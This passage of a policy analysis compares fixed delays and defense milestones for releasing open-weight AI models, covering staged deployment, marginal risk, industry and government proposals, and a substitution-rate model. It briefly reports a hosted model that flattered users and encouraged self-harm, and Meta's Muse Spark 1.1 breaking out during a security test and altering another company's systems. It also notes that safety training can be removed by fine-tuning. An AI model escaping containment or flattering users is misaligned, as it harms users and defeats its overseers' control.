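# Fixed Delays and Defense Milestones for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

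## What a delayed open-weight release is for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the most capable models instead stay on the developer's servers, and people use them through a website or a programming interface. A developer that plans to publish a model can host it this way first and post the download later. The delay gives time to prepare to the people who will have to deal with misuse, such as maintainers of widely used software, companies that make synthetic DNA to order, and anyone who runs filters against harmful content. During the delay, the developer can still see what users do with the model and cut them off.

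The developer can set the end of the delay in advance as a fixed date, or it can wait until defenses meet a stated condition, for example that maintainers have patched a certain list of programs. The choice matters more because a developer that publishes too early cannot correct the mistake.

### Why nobody can take weights back

A model turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve the results. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the effects of publishing a model's weights in a 2024 report. Outsiders can customize the model, for good or harmful purposes, far more cheaply than they could train one. They can also run it on their own machines, which suits a hospital that must keep patient data in-house but prevents the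 developer from seeing how the model is used. The developer can no longer moderate that use or revoke access.

Customizing a model can include removing its safety measures. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run it without them. Safety training changes the weights themselves, but further training on new examples, known as fine-tuning, can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defenses of this kind withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams attacked them. It adds that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

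Once someone downloads a model, the developer loses its other controls over that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a host: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting anomalies, investigating abuse, banning users, improving the safeguards, and shutting the model off. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

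The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that withdrawing a model from download can slow its spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. But existing copies remain. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept circulating after its withdrawal, even though people had discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Some publishers also release models through channels that no one can shut down. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server.

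The simplest argument for a delay is that it keeps a choice available. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This does not justify waiting indefinitely, because defenders are among those who benefit from open weights. They can adapt the model and run it on their own infrastructure without depending on a few closed providers.

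### What happens while the model is closed

A closed deployment is a period in which people can use a model only through access that its developer controls. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in July 2026 after releasing its open-weight model Inkling, describes one that widens access in stages.

Selected defenders get the model first, so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before others can exploit them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Security researchers follow a similar custom when they tell a vendor about a flaw privately and give it time to ship a patch before they publish.

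Monitored public access comes next. Anyone can use the hosted model, and the developer watches for misuse that might grow once the controls are removed. The developer can also offer hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model on their own data but the weights stay on the provider's servers. This is the closest rehearsal for releasing the weights, since users can change the model's behavior but the provider can still revoke their access. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using this stage as a rehearsal will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. The developer accepts some exposure to misuse in order to learn from it before the last stage, when it releases the weights.

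Z.AI, a Chinese developer, followed roughly this course with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, the company then widened hosted access, and it published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations. The online post *Staged release* describes a similar, earlier case in which OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, starting with smaller versions.

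The valuable part of a closed deployment is the defender head start, the time in which defenders can use a capability and attackers cannot. It is usually shorter than the deployment. Defenders learn by working with a capable model, but each widening of access, as Thinking Machines concedes, also widens the set of people who can misuse it. Once the public can log in, attackers can log in too, and they can try to talk the model out of its refusals. Monitoring and bans still hinder them, though no longer as completely as a locked door. Six months of closed deployment might thus contain six weeks in which only defenders had the model. (The policy researcher Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" is a broader quantity, running from the first demonstration of a capability by anyone to its wide availability.)

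### A date or a condition

Under a fixed delay, a developer publishes a model's weights a set time after a stated starting event. For example, a developer might open a hosted model to the public on 1 March and commit to posting the weights six months later, on 1 September. Anyone could tell on 2 September whether the developer had kept that commitment.

A defense milestone is a stated, checkable condition about defenses that must hold before the developer publishes the weights. Suppose the same developer has used its model to find flaws in fifty widely used programs. It promises to post the weights when repaired versions of those programs run on 90% of the servers that use them. The 90% measures coverage, the share of exposed systems that a defense protects, so a patch counts only where it has been installed.

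A fixed delay fails if software flaws remain unrepaired when it ends. The maintainers of half the programs may never have asked for access, or may have received a list of flaws that they had no staff to repair. The developer still releases the weights on 1 September, as it promised.

The milestone can fail in two ways. Coverage may climb to 70% and stay there because the remaining servers have owners who never update them. The model then stays closed for years, and researchers and firms that planned around an open model do without it. Alternatively, the developer, which wants to publish, may count only the servers whose owners answered a survey, find that 90% of those have the repair, and declare the milestone met. The public is then as exposed as under the failed date, and people wrongly believe the work is done.

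These errors are not equally bad, because a developer can still abandon a milestone that has stayed unmet for too long and publish, but it cannot undo a release made on a premature date or after a milestone was falsely declared met. Someone who worries most about catastrophic misuse will therefore tend to prefer a milestone, while someone who suspects that the release will be postponed indefinitely will tend to prefer a fixed date.

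Real waits do not always fit either type. The Chinese company Moonshot came close to a pure fixed delay in October 2026. It launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A twelve-day wait can show that a developer keeps to a date, but it leaves little time to patch problems. OpenAI gave neither a date nor a public condition when it postponed its own open-weight model in July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not yet know how long it would need, and its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated," as The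 Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. The model came out that August, but without a date or condition to compare against, outsiders could not tell whether it was early or late.

### What a release rule has to specify

A date or a condition alone does not fully specify a release rule. Five parts of the rule need to be set in writing before the closed deployment begins, while the developer does not yet know which choices will suit it. The table gives these parts for the two invented rules.

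| Part | Fixed delay | Defense milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | The hosted model opens to the public | Maintainers of the fifty programs receive access |
| End condition | Six months have passed | Repaired versions run on 90% of the relevant servers |
| Certifier | Hardly needed, since anyone can check the date | A security firm that the developer names in advance |
| Exceptions | The developer may postpone once, for 60 days, if testers find a new dangerous capability | The certifier may strike a program that no one maintains any longer, giving public reasons |
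| A rival publishes first | The date stands | The developer reviews within two weeks whether waiting still protects anyone |

The event that starts the delay deserves more attention than it usually gets. A six-month delay that starts when defenders receive the model is a different promise from one that starts at its public launch. If the developer counts from the end of training, most of the six months could pass before anyone outside has used the model.

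The certifier is whoever decides that a milestone has been met. The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a real example of an end condition with a certifier on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its risk policy. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a model DeepSeek has cleared for hosted service now needs separate approval before its weights are released. The company tests the model without its server-side filters, since those are not included with the weights, and an ethics committee must approve the release of its more capable models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese press account, reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from the teams that release them. Still,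 the certifier belongs to the company that wants to publish, it relies on expert judgment rather than a numerical threshold, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models. An outsider could confirm that the committee had approved a release but would struggle to determine whether the approval was justified.

Exceptions to the release rule need limits. If the developer can postpone release "for safety reasons", a fixed delay becomes open-ended. The developer could also meet a 90% coverage target without further work if it were allowed to drop difficult items from the list. The exceptions should also cover a leak or theft of the weights, which would end the closed deployment regardless of the rule.

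A rule can implicitly include the last part, what happens if a rival publishes first. DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers in each area of risk. The lowest tier, where standard release procedures apply, covers models weaker than the strongest one already available for download. Under that wording, a rival that releases a stronger model for download can immediately move a waiting DeepSeek model into the lowest tier, even if nothing about the model or the world's defenses has improved.

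### Safe, ready, and already out there

Discussions of delay tend to conflate three separate questions. The first is what harm someone could do with the model, including after removing its safety training. The second is whether defenders have the patches, screening or filters to limit that harm. The third is whether withholding the model changes anything, given what people can already download.

Thinking Machines separates the first two under the headings "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?" A model that could not do serious damage even after tampering needs no delay, while one that could may become tolerable to release later, even with its weights unchanged, because society has become better able to withstand harm. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the same capability can fall above or below the release threshold depending on when the release happens. A defense milestone is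 a rule about the ecosystem's readiness. DeepSeek's policy is mostly about the model and its competitors, and none of the reported conditions for its middle tier requires anyone outside the company to have finished a repair.

Marginal risk is the additional risk that publishing a model's weights creates, beyond the risk from technology people already have. Under NTIA's definition, which is the fullest, the risk must be greater than it would be if the same kind of model stayed closed, greater than the risk from lesser AI models or ordinary tools such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. The last comparison matters most for a delay. If attackers have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the same capability, then keeping this model closed disadvantages its legitimate users and hinders attackers very little.

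A model can be highly capable and still score low on this measure. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. Thinking Machines relied on the same kind of comparison for Inkling. It had four outside organizations test the model, trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That finding would justify publishing without a wait, but it would not show that anyone was ready for the models already in circulation.

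Marginal risk is hard to measure in advance. NTIA observed that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence that a model is too dangerous to release may appear only after its release. A closed deployment helps somewhat because outsiders can compare the hosted model with downloadable ones before its weights are released.

The comparison can also mislead when developers repeat it for each release. NTIA warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk accumulate, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the strongest one available and then becomes the baseline for the next. According to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

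## How proposals and developers have framed the choice

Writers on open weights have argued much more about whether a developer should wait before publishing than about what should end the wait. Among the main proposals, one is for a full defense milestone and one is based on a release schedule. Most of the others that set any condition would test the model itself, and a model can pass such a test before defenders have done anything.

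### Adaptation buffers

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2025 essay by Toner, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner accepts two premises common in AI safety circles, that AI will make it much easier to hack infrastructure or build bioweapons and that some people will certainly try. She rejects the conclusion that the only safe course is to keep capable models out of general reach for good, because matching any given level of performance gets cheaper over time, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Anyone trying to contain a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, therefore has more and more people and machines to watch. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium,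 until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner's alternative is to treat the time between the first capable model and its widely available equivalents as an adaptation buffer, and to use it to build defenses. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and Toner counts the existing habit of keeping frontier models private for months or years as useful friction. Better forecasting can lengthen it without delaying any release, because defenders can start work once they know what is coming. She thought the buffer for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already begun, because OpenAI's documentation for its Deep Research tool described the company's models as on the cusp of it.

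Toner writes that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, they often turn out to want something milder, including delaying open releases of new capabilities "by a year or two". This is her impression from conversations, and she does not specify when the delay would start. A year counted from anyone's first demonstration of a capability may end well before a year counted from a particular developer's hosted launch. Toner finds the milder position close to her own but does not recommend that delay or set another date or milestone. She lists things to do during a buffer, from screening DNA orders to planning the recovery from large cyberattacks, but warns that she is no expert in those fields and that the list is only a sketch.

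Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, describe three drawbacks of a buffer. The public gets useful products later, and organizations without early access fall behind those that have it. Outsiders also lose the means to check a developer's claims, so they have to take its word that a model is dangerous enough to hold back. This last problem applies to both fixed delays and defense milestones, because the developer's own assessment usually starts the wait in either case.

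Ee and Kraprayoon also argue that defenders can easily waste the time a delay gives them. They compare this to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept infections low for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and few of the vulnerable elderly took them. Similarly, a hospital or water utility gains nothing from a closed deployment if it has no staff to install a new tool. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to identify the most exposed defenders, pay for tools those defenders can run, and send engineers to set them up. One US program, ARPA-H's UPGRADE, is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

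This is relevant to how to write a release rule, though none of it is one. If a milestone covered only large software firms, the developer could meet it and release the model while the hospital was still exposed.

### A milestone modeled on disclosure in cryptography

Security researchers face a smaller version of this problem, and their custom is to warn a vendor before publishing a flaw. Attackers would use the flaw if it were published immediately, but nobody would repair it if its finder kept it secret. When Google broke SHA-1, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, it announced the result but waited 90 days to release the details needed to repeat the attack, so that people could switch to another function.

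Some AI safety writers have tentatively proposed applying this practice to model weights. Before publication, an evaluator would test the model with the fine-tuning and outside tools that real users would have, to establish which serious new harms it makes possible. The developer would disclose those capabilities and help the affected parties prepare. For a model that writes convincing phishing messages, preparation might mean a widely available tool that detects them very reliably. For one that helps people make pathogens, it might mean requiring all DNA companies to screen their orders or close. The developer could publish the weights once society could withstand everyone having the model. If nobody could find a defense against some catastrophic use, the weights would stay closed.

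This is a defense milestone, the purest of those proposed, but it drops the fixed delay that made the original practice work in cryptography. Vendors there hurry because they know the details will be disclosed on a certain day. If the weights stay closed until everyone is ready, a DNA company that would rather not pay for screening can hold up the release by doing nothing. Proponents recognize this problem and suggest that governments fine companies that delay, so a developer could not make the rule work alone. They also leave open who would certify that society is ready.

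Readiness may not last, because a model that is harmless with today's tools may become dangerous when combined with next year's, after the developer has published it.

The effect of such a rule depends on how AI develops. If dangerous capabilities arrive soon and defenses take decades, the rule works as a ban. If a model adds no serious new harm, the developer only has to evaluate it. That may help the rule win support, since people who disagree about the future could agree to the same text while expecting different results.

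### Stages, tiers and trailing the frontier

Among developers, Thinking Machines has published something close to a defense milestone. It widens access in stages, and each step depends on what the company has learned about the model and whether the surrounding defenses are ready, so a model could in principle stay at hosted fine-tuning indefinitely and never be released. The company wants the stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant, but it sets no deadline.

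The company acknowledges that it has not yet worked out what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which developments should pause the process, or how to measure readiness. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. For now it decides case by case, and outsiders have no standard against which to check its decisions.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers instead of stages. The degree of openness would depend on how well a developer has demonstrated that release is safe. Developers could still release most models openly. If a frontier model exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as the medical database UK Biobank vets the people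 who use its records. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods.

The tiers have no timetable and depend mainly on evidence about the model and its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues also call for investment in society's preparedness, but they do not make release wait for any particular defense. They accept that some models may never qualify for any open tier. They also note that under any voluntary rule, including a fixed release date, one company's caution does little to bind another. For example, in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, while DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 scored higher on general capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the same thing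 as Anthropic's risk tests.

Some developers have followed a simpler practice of openly releasing models that trail the frontier while keeping their best ones closed. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, observed that OpenAI and Meta were converging on this approach. OpenAI approved its gpt-oss model partly because stronger closed models existed, and it released one of them, GPT-5, two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems. Under this practice, a developer can release an open model once it has a better closed one, regardless of how much time has passed or whether defenders have used the better model.

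### The case against waiting

Brooks, who once led public policy for the company behind Stable Diffusion, described that gap to oppose it. He argued that the case for a restriction depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on how confident anyone can be in that estimate. He thought the evidence for catastrophic misuse was too thin. The drawbacks of keeping open models behind were clearer to him, because businesses and public agencies would have to rent their most capable tools from a handful of companies and could not inspect or adapt them. By 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

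Later evidence weakens part of this argument, though not Brooks's point about who bears the burden of a delay. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview could, without human guidance, write working exploits for the flaws it found. That shows a capability, not harm done with it, but it is far stronger evidence than Brooks had.

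If necessary, Brooks would accept a duty to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute, and document a considered decision. A developer could do all of this during a short closed deployment, so his position is compatible with a brief wait for evaluation but not with a standing gap between open and closed models.

The industry's objection came in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24 that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other organizations signed in response to talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open-weight models. The signatories grant that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a wide community of researchers will find and fix weaknesses a single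 company would miss. They add that closed models concentrate risk, because someone can breach them and a failure may stay hidden from outsiders.

The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but does not discuss a temporary delay. Its argument about defenders is stronger against a ban than against six months of closed deployment, because defenders could use the hosted model during those months. The argument's strength against a delay depends on whether hosted access reaches the people who need it. The hospitals that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about are an obvious gap in that access.

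Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more concerned with government power. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that keeping AI capabilities scarce would require more and more of this kind of intervention, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and openly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. The US government similarly restricted encryption software in the past and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and commerce came to depend on encryption.

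If restriction gains only months, Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, such as paying people who report software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and using AI to probe the defenses of hospitals and power grids. A defense milestone might list the same tasks, but Kapoor and Narayanan would not make any release depend on the result. They say governments neglect such work because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies on its own. A milestone that relies on public agencies could therefore stay unmet for a long time.

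They do allow for a short wait. Evaluations before deployment rank low on their scale of extraordinary measures and, if done well, could give defenders more time. By the same criteria, a developer's choice to hold back its own weights for some months is even milder because it uses no government power, although it acts on anticipated harm and makes innocent users wait.

### Testing the model, and a schedule in return

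Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 27, Amodei explained why in a statement that Anthropic published. He rejects a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He adds that the testing would have to include China to be effective.

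Amodei disagrees with the letter largely because he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while building defenses takes years even in the best case. If he is right, a six-month delay would do little against that threat, and an honestly applied milestone could keep a model closed for years. Amodei draws neither conclusion. In his statement, he sets no waiting period or condition about defenses, and he does not explain what should happen to an open model that fails its tests.

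In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a more detailed framework, which would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Critics suspect the company's motives. Masnick (2026), writing at Techdirt, pointed out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and argued that it wants to ban everything that makes such models good. On the other side, Nvidia, which organized the industry letter, also has an interest because it sells the chips that open models run on.

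OpenAI also proposed a framework in June 2026, this one with a deadline. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and if it failed to finish in time, the developer could release it anyway. The deadline works like a backstop date, the date on which a milestone rule ends even if nobody has met the milestone. The institute notes that the requirement therefore binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules that include evaluation gates before deployment.

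The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, makes the opposite complaint, that American companies release too little. Their open releases are voluntary and one-off, so people who build on open models cannot plan around them and turn to Chinese models instead. The leading developers want legal protection from antitrust law, known as a safe harbor, so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes that any company claiming this protection commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.

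This proposal combines a date and a condition more clearly than any of the others, and its schedule is meant to make companies publish. However, the condition is again about the model. An evaluator might consider the state of the world's defenses when judging risk, but the proposal's summary includes no requirement that any defense be in place.

### The state of legislation

None of the main American and European measures in force or pending in early December 2026 appears to set a date for publishing weights or to make publication depend on the state of defenses. Governments have mostly asked whether a model is dangerous, and some of their rules exclude open weights.

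The closest US policy comes to a fixed delay is an executive order of June 2, 2026. It calls for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). PBS reported that some in the industry had expected a longer period, and that President Trump had declined to sign an earlier version because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The 30-day limit applies to the government's access and does not require defenders to finish any work before release.

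The framework that officials previewed in August covered only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that they were considering extending it to open-weight ones. The administration does not plan to publish the text, according to Fortune (2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objected to the exemption for open-weight models, using Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken out during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Meta could not recall those weights once they were published, but the August framework would have exempted them from the review that applied to closed models.

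Members of Congress have since proposed stronger federal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the administration already does.

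Such rules could well reach open weights. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy. But the three bills' shared structure includes neither a waiting period for weights nor a test of whether defenders are ready. A regulator with the power to block a release could presumably require either as a condition of approval.

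Other American measures also do not tie release to a fixed delay or a defense milestone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A bill covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026 and that those that passed mostly mirror what companies already do. NTIA had earlier advised the federal government to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, but these criteria also concern the model rather than the state of defenses. In Europe, Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of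 practice accompanying the EU's AI Act encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is so difficult.

Export controls can stop a release or a hosted service by requiring a license, but they cannot switch off copies of weights that have already been published. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not verify every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

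### The proposals compared

The table classifies each proposal by what would end the wait before release. "Model test" means a condition that concerns only the model, so it is neither a date nor a defense milestone.

| Proposal | Type | Trigger for release | Certifier | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Neither | None | None | How long to wait and which defenses to finish |
| The view that Toner reports | Date | A year or two of delay | None needed | The starting event |
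| Disclosure model from cryptography | Milestone | Society can withstand the model's new harms | Left open | How to measure readiness; any backstop date |
| Özcan and colleagues | Model test | Evidence that release is safe enough | Not settled; safety institutes would help set standards | Threshold values and timing |
| Ee and Kraprayoon | Neither | None | None | When restricted access should end |
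| Thinking Machines | Milestone in outline | Evidence about the model and the readiness of defenses | The company, by implication | Measures of readiness; criteria for each stage |
| Brooks | Neither; opposes enforced gaps | If necessary, an outside evaluation and a documented decision | The developer decides | How much evidence would justify a restriction |
| Industry letter | Neither; opposes restrictions | None | None | Whether a temporary wait is acceptable |
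| Kapoor and Narayanan | Neither; prefer resilience | None | None | How long an evaluation before deployment may last |
| Amodei's statement for Anthropic | Model test | Mandatory safety testing | Not named | The pass mark; what follows a failure |
| OpenAI's June framework, as the Institute for Security and Technology describes it | Model test with a deadline | CAISI finishes, or its time runs out | CAISI evaluates but cannot block | How CAISI would get enough staff and tools |
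| Manhattan Institute | Mixture of schedule and model test | A scheduled release, after a risk evaluation | Independent evaluators | In its summary, any role for defenders' readiness |

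## Checking whether a delay would hold back attackers at all

A fixed delay and a defense milestone both work only if keeping the weights private keeps a capability away from attackers. It doesn't for attackers who already have a substitute, so before choosing between the two, a developer needs to know which attackers either one would hold back, and for how long.

### Substitution rates

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. While a developer keeps a model closed, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for another way to get the same capability. They may build a comparable model, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or download a model that a foreign company has published. Commey gives each group a substitution rate, λ, which measures how quickly those who still lack a substitute find one.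 If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

In Commey's main example, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Commey chose these rates as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. It is plausible that some attackers would be faster than some defenders, since a criminal organization can use theft and intermediaries and a small hospital cannot.

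Commey then adds up the time each group spends with the capability, using a discount rate, ρ, to give later years less weight. Immediate release would give either group 1/ρ discounted years. Keeping the model closed permanently reduces that total by 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years, so the group with the higher λ loses less. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers lose 1/(0.95 + 0.35), or 0.77 discounted years, and defenders lose 1/(0.70 + 0.35), or 0.95. Commey calls this result access inversion, meaning that restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

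The effect is much smaller for a temporary delay. At the same rates and without discounting, a six-month delay would keep the capability from attackers for an average of 4.8 months and from defenders for 5.1. About 38% of attackers and 30% of defenders would find a substitute within the six months, so the delay would hold back most of each group for its full length. Access inversion is a stronger objection to permanent closure than to a delay of a few months, unless attackers find substitutes far faster than in Commey's example.

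A second result concerns a particular date. Compared with keeping the model closed, releasing it now raises a group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. The other factor, e^(−λt), is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. If q is 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. After three years the figures fall to 0.06 and 0.12, because by then most of both groups would have found a substitute anyway.

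### When release helps attackers more

Commey gives two counterexamples to the idea that release always adds more to defenders' capability than to attackers'. In one, the model is equally useful to both, but defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. Releasing the model after one year adds e^(−0.2), or 0.82, to the attackers' capability and e^(−1.5), or 0.22, to the defenders'. Attackers gain about 3.7 times as much because most defenders would have found substitutes by then. Something similar could happen if legitimate organizations can easily buy access to good hosted models and attackers struggle to get any.

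In the other, attackers are faster, with a rate of 2 against the defenders' 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them. Release then adds 5 × e^(−2), or 0.68, to the attackers and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, to the defenders. The attackers' speed almost cancels the model's greater usefulness to them, but release still adds slightly more to their side. After about thirteen months it adds more to the defenders, so the answer depends on which date the developer cares about. Anyone who shares Amodei's view of biology, where an attack may take far less work than the defense against it, should expect q to be higher for attackers.

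Low-skill attackers change the answer more than either example does. They do not steal weights or train their own models, so their substitution rate is close to zero while the model stays closed. The factor e^(−λt) then stays near 1, and release gives them the full value of the model whenever it happens. In Commey's main example, they would gain 1.0 per unit of usefulness after a year, twice what defenders gain. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even though it barely affects a foreign intelligence service. Commey considers the extreme case in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Keeping the model closed then takes tools from defenders without weakening the state, so the misuse and rare severe losses it prevents elsewhere have to outweigh the loss to defenders.

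To translate these gains into harms and benefits that can be compared, we need to estimate how much damage each kind of attacker would do with the extra capability, how much defenders would prevent, and how much harm would come from being unable to recall the weights. Commey ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions through a fuller version of the model. Immediate release with default safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, and keeping the model closed in 18.3%. But the share favoring closure ranged from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. Because the percentages depend on the chosen ranges, they are not the odds that each policy is best.

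The model also leaves out the event that matters most to an open-weight developer, which is a rival publishing comparable weights. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently and at steady rates, but such a release gives everyone the same substitute on the same day, including low-skill attackers whose rate had been close to zero.

### How far open weights trail closed models

Nobody has measured substitution rates, but several evaluators have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones at hacking.

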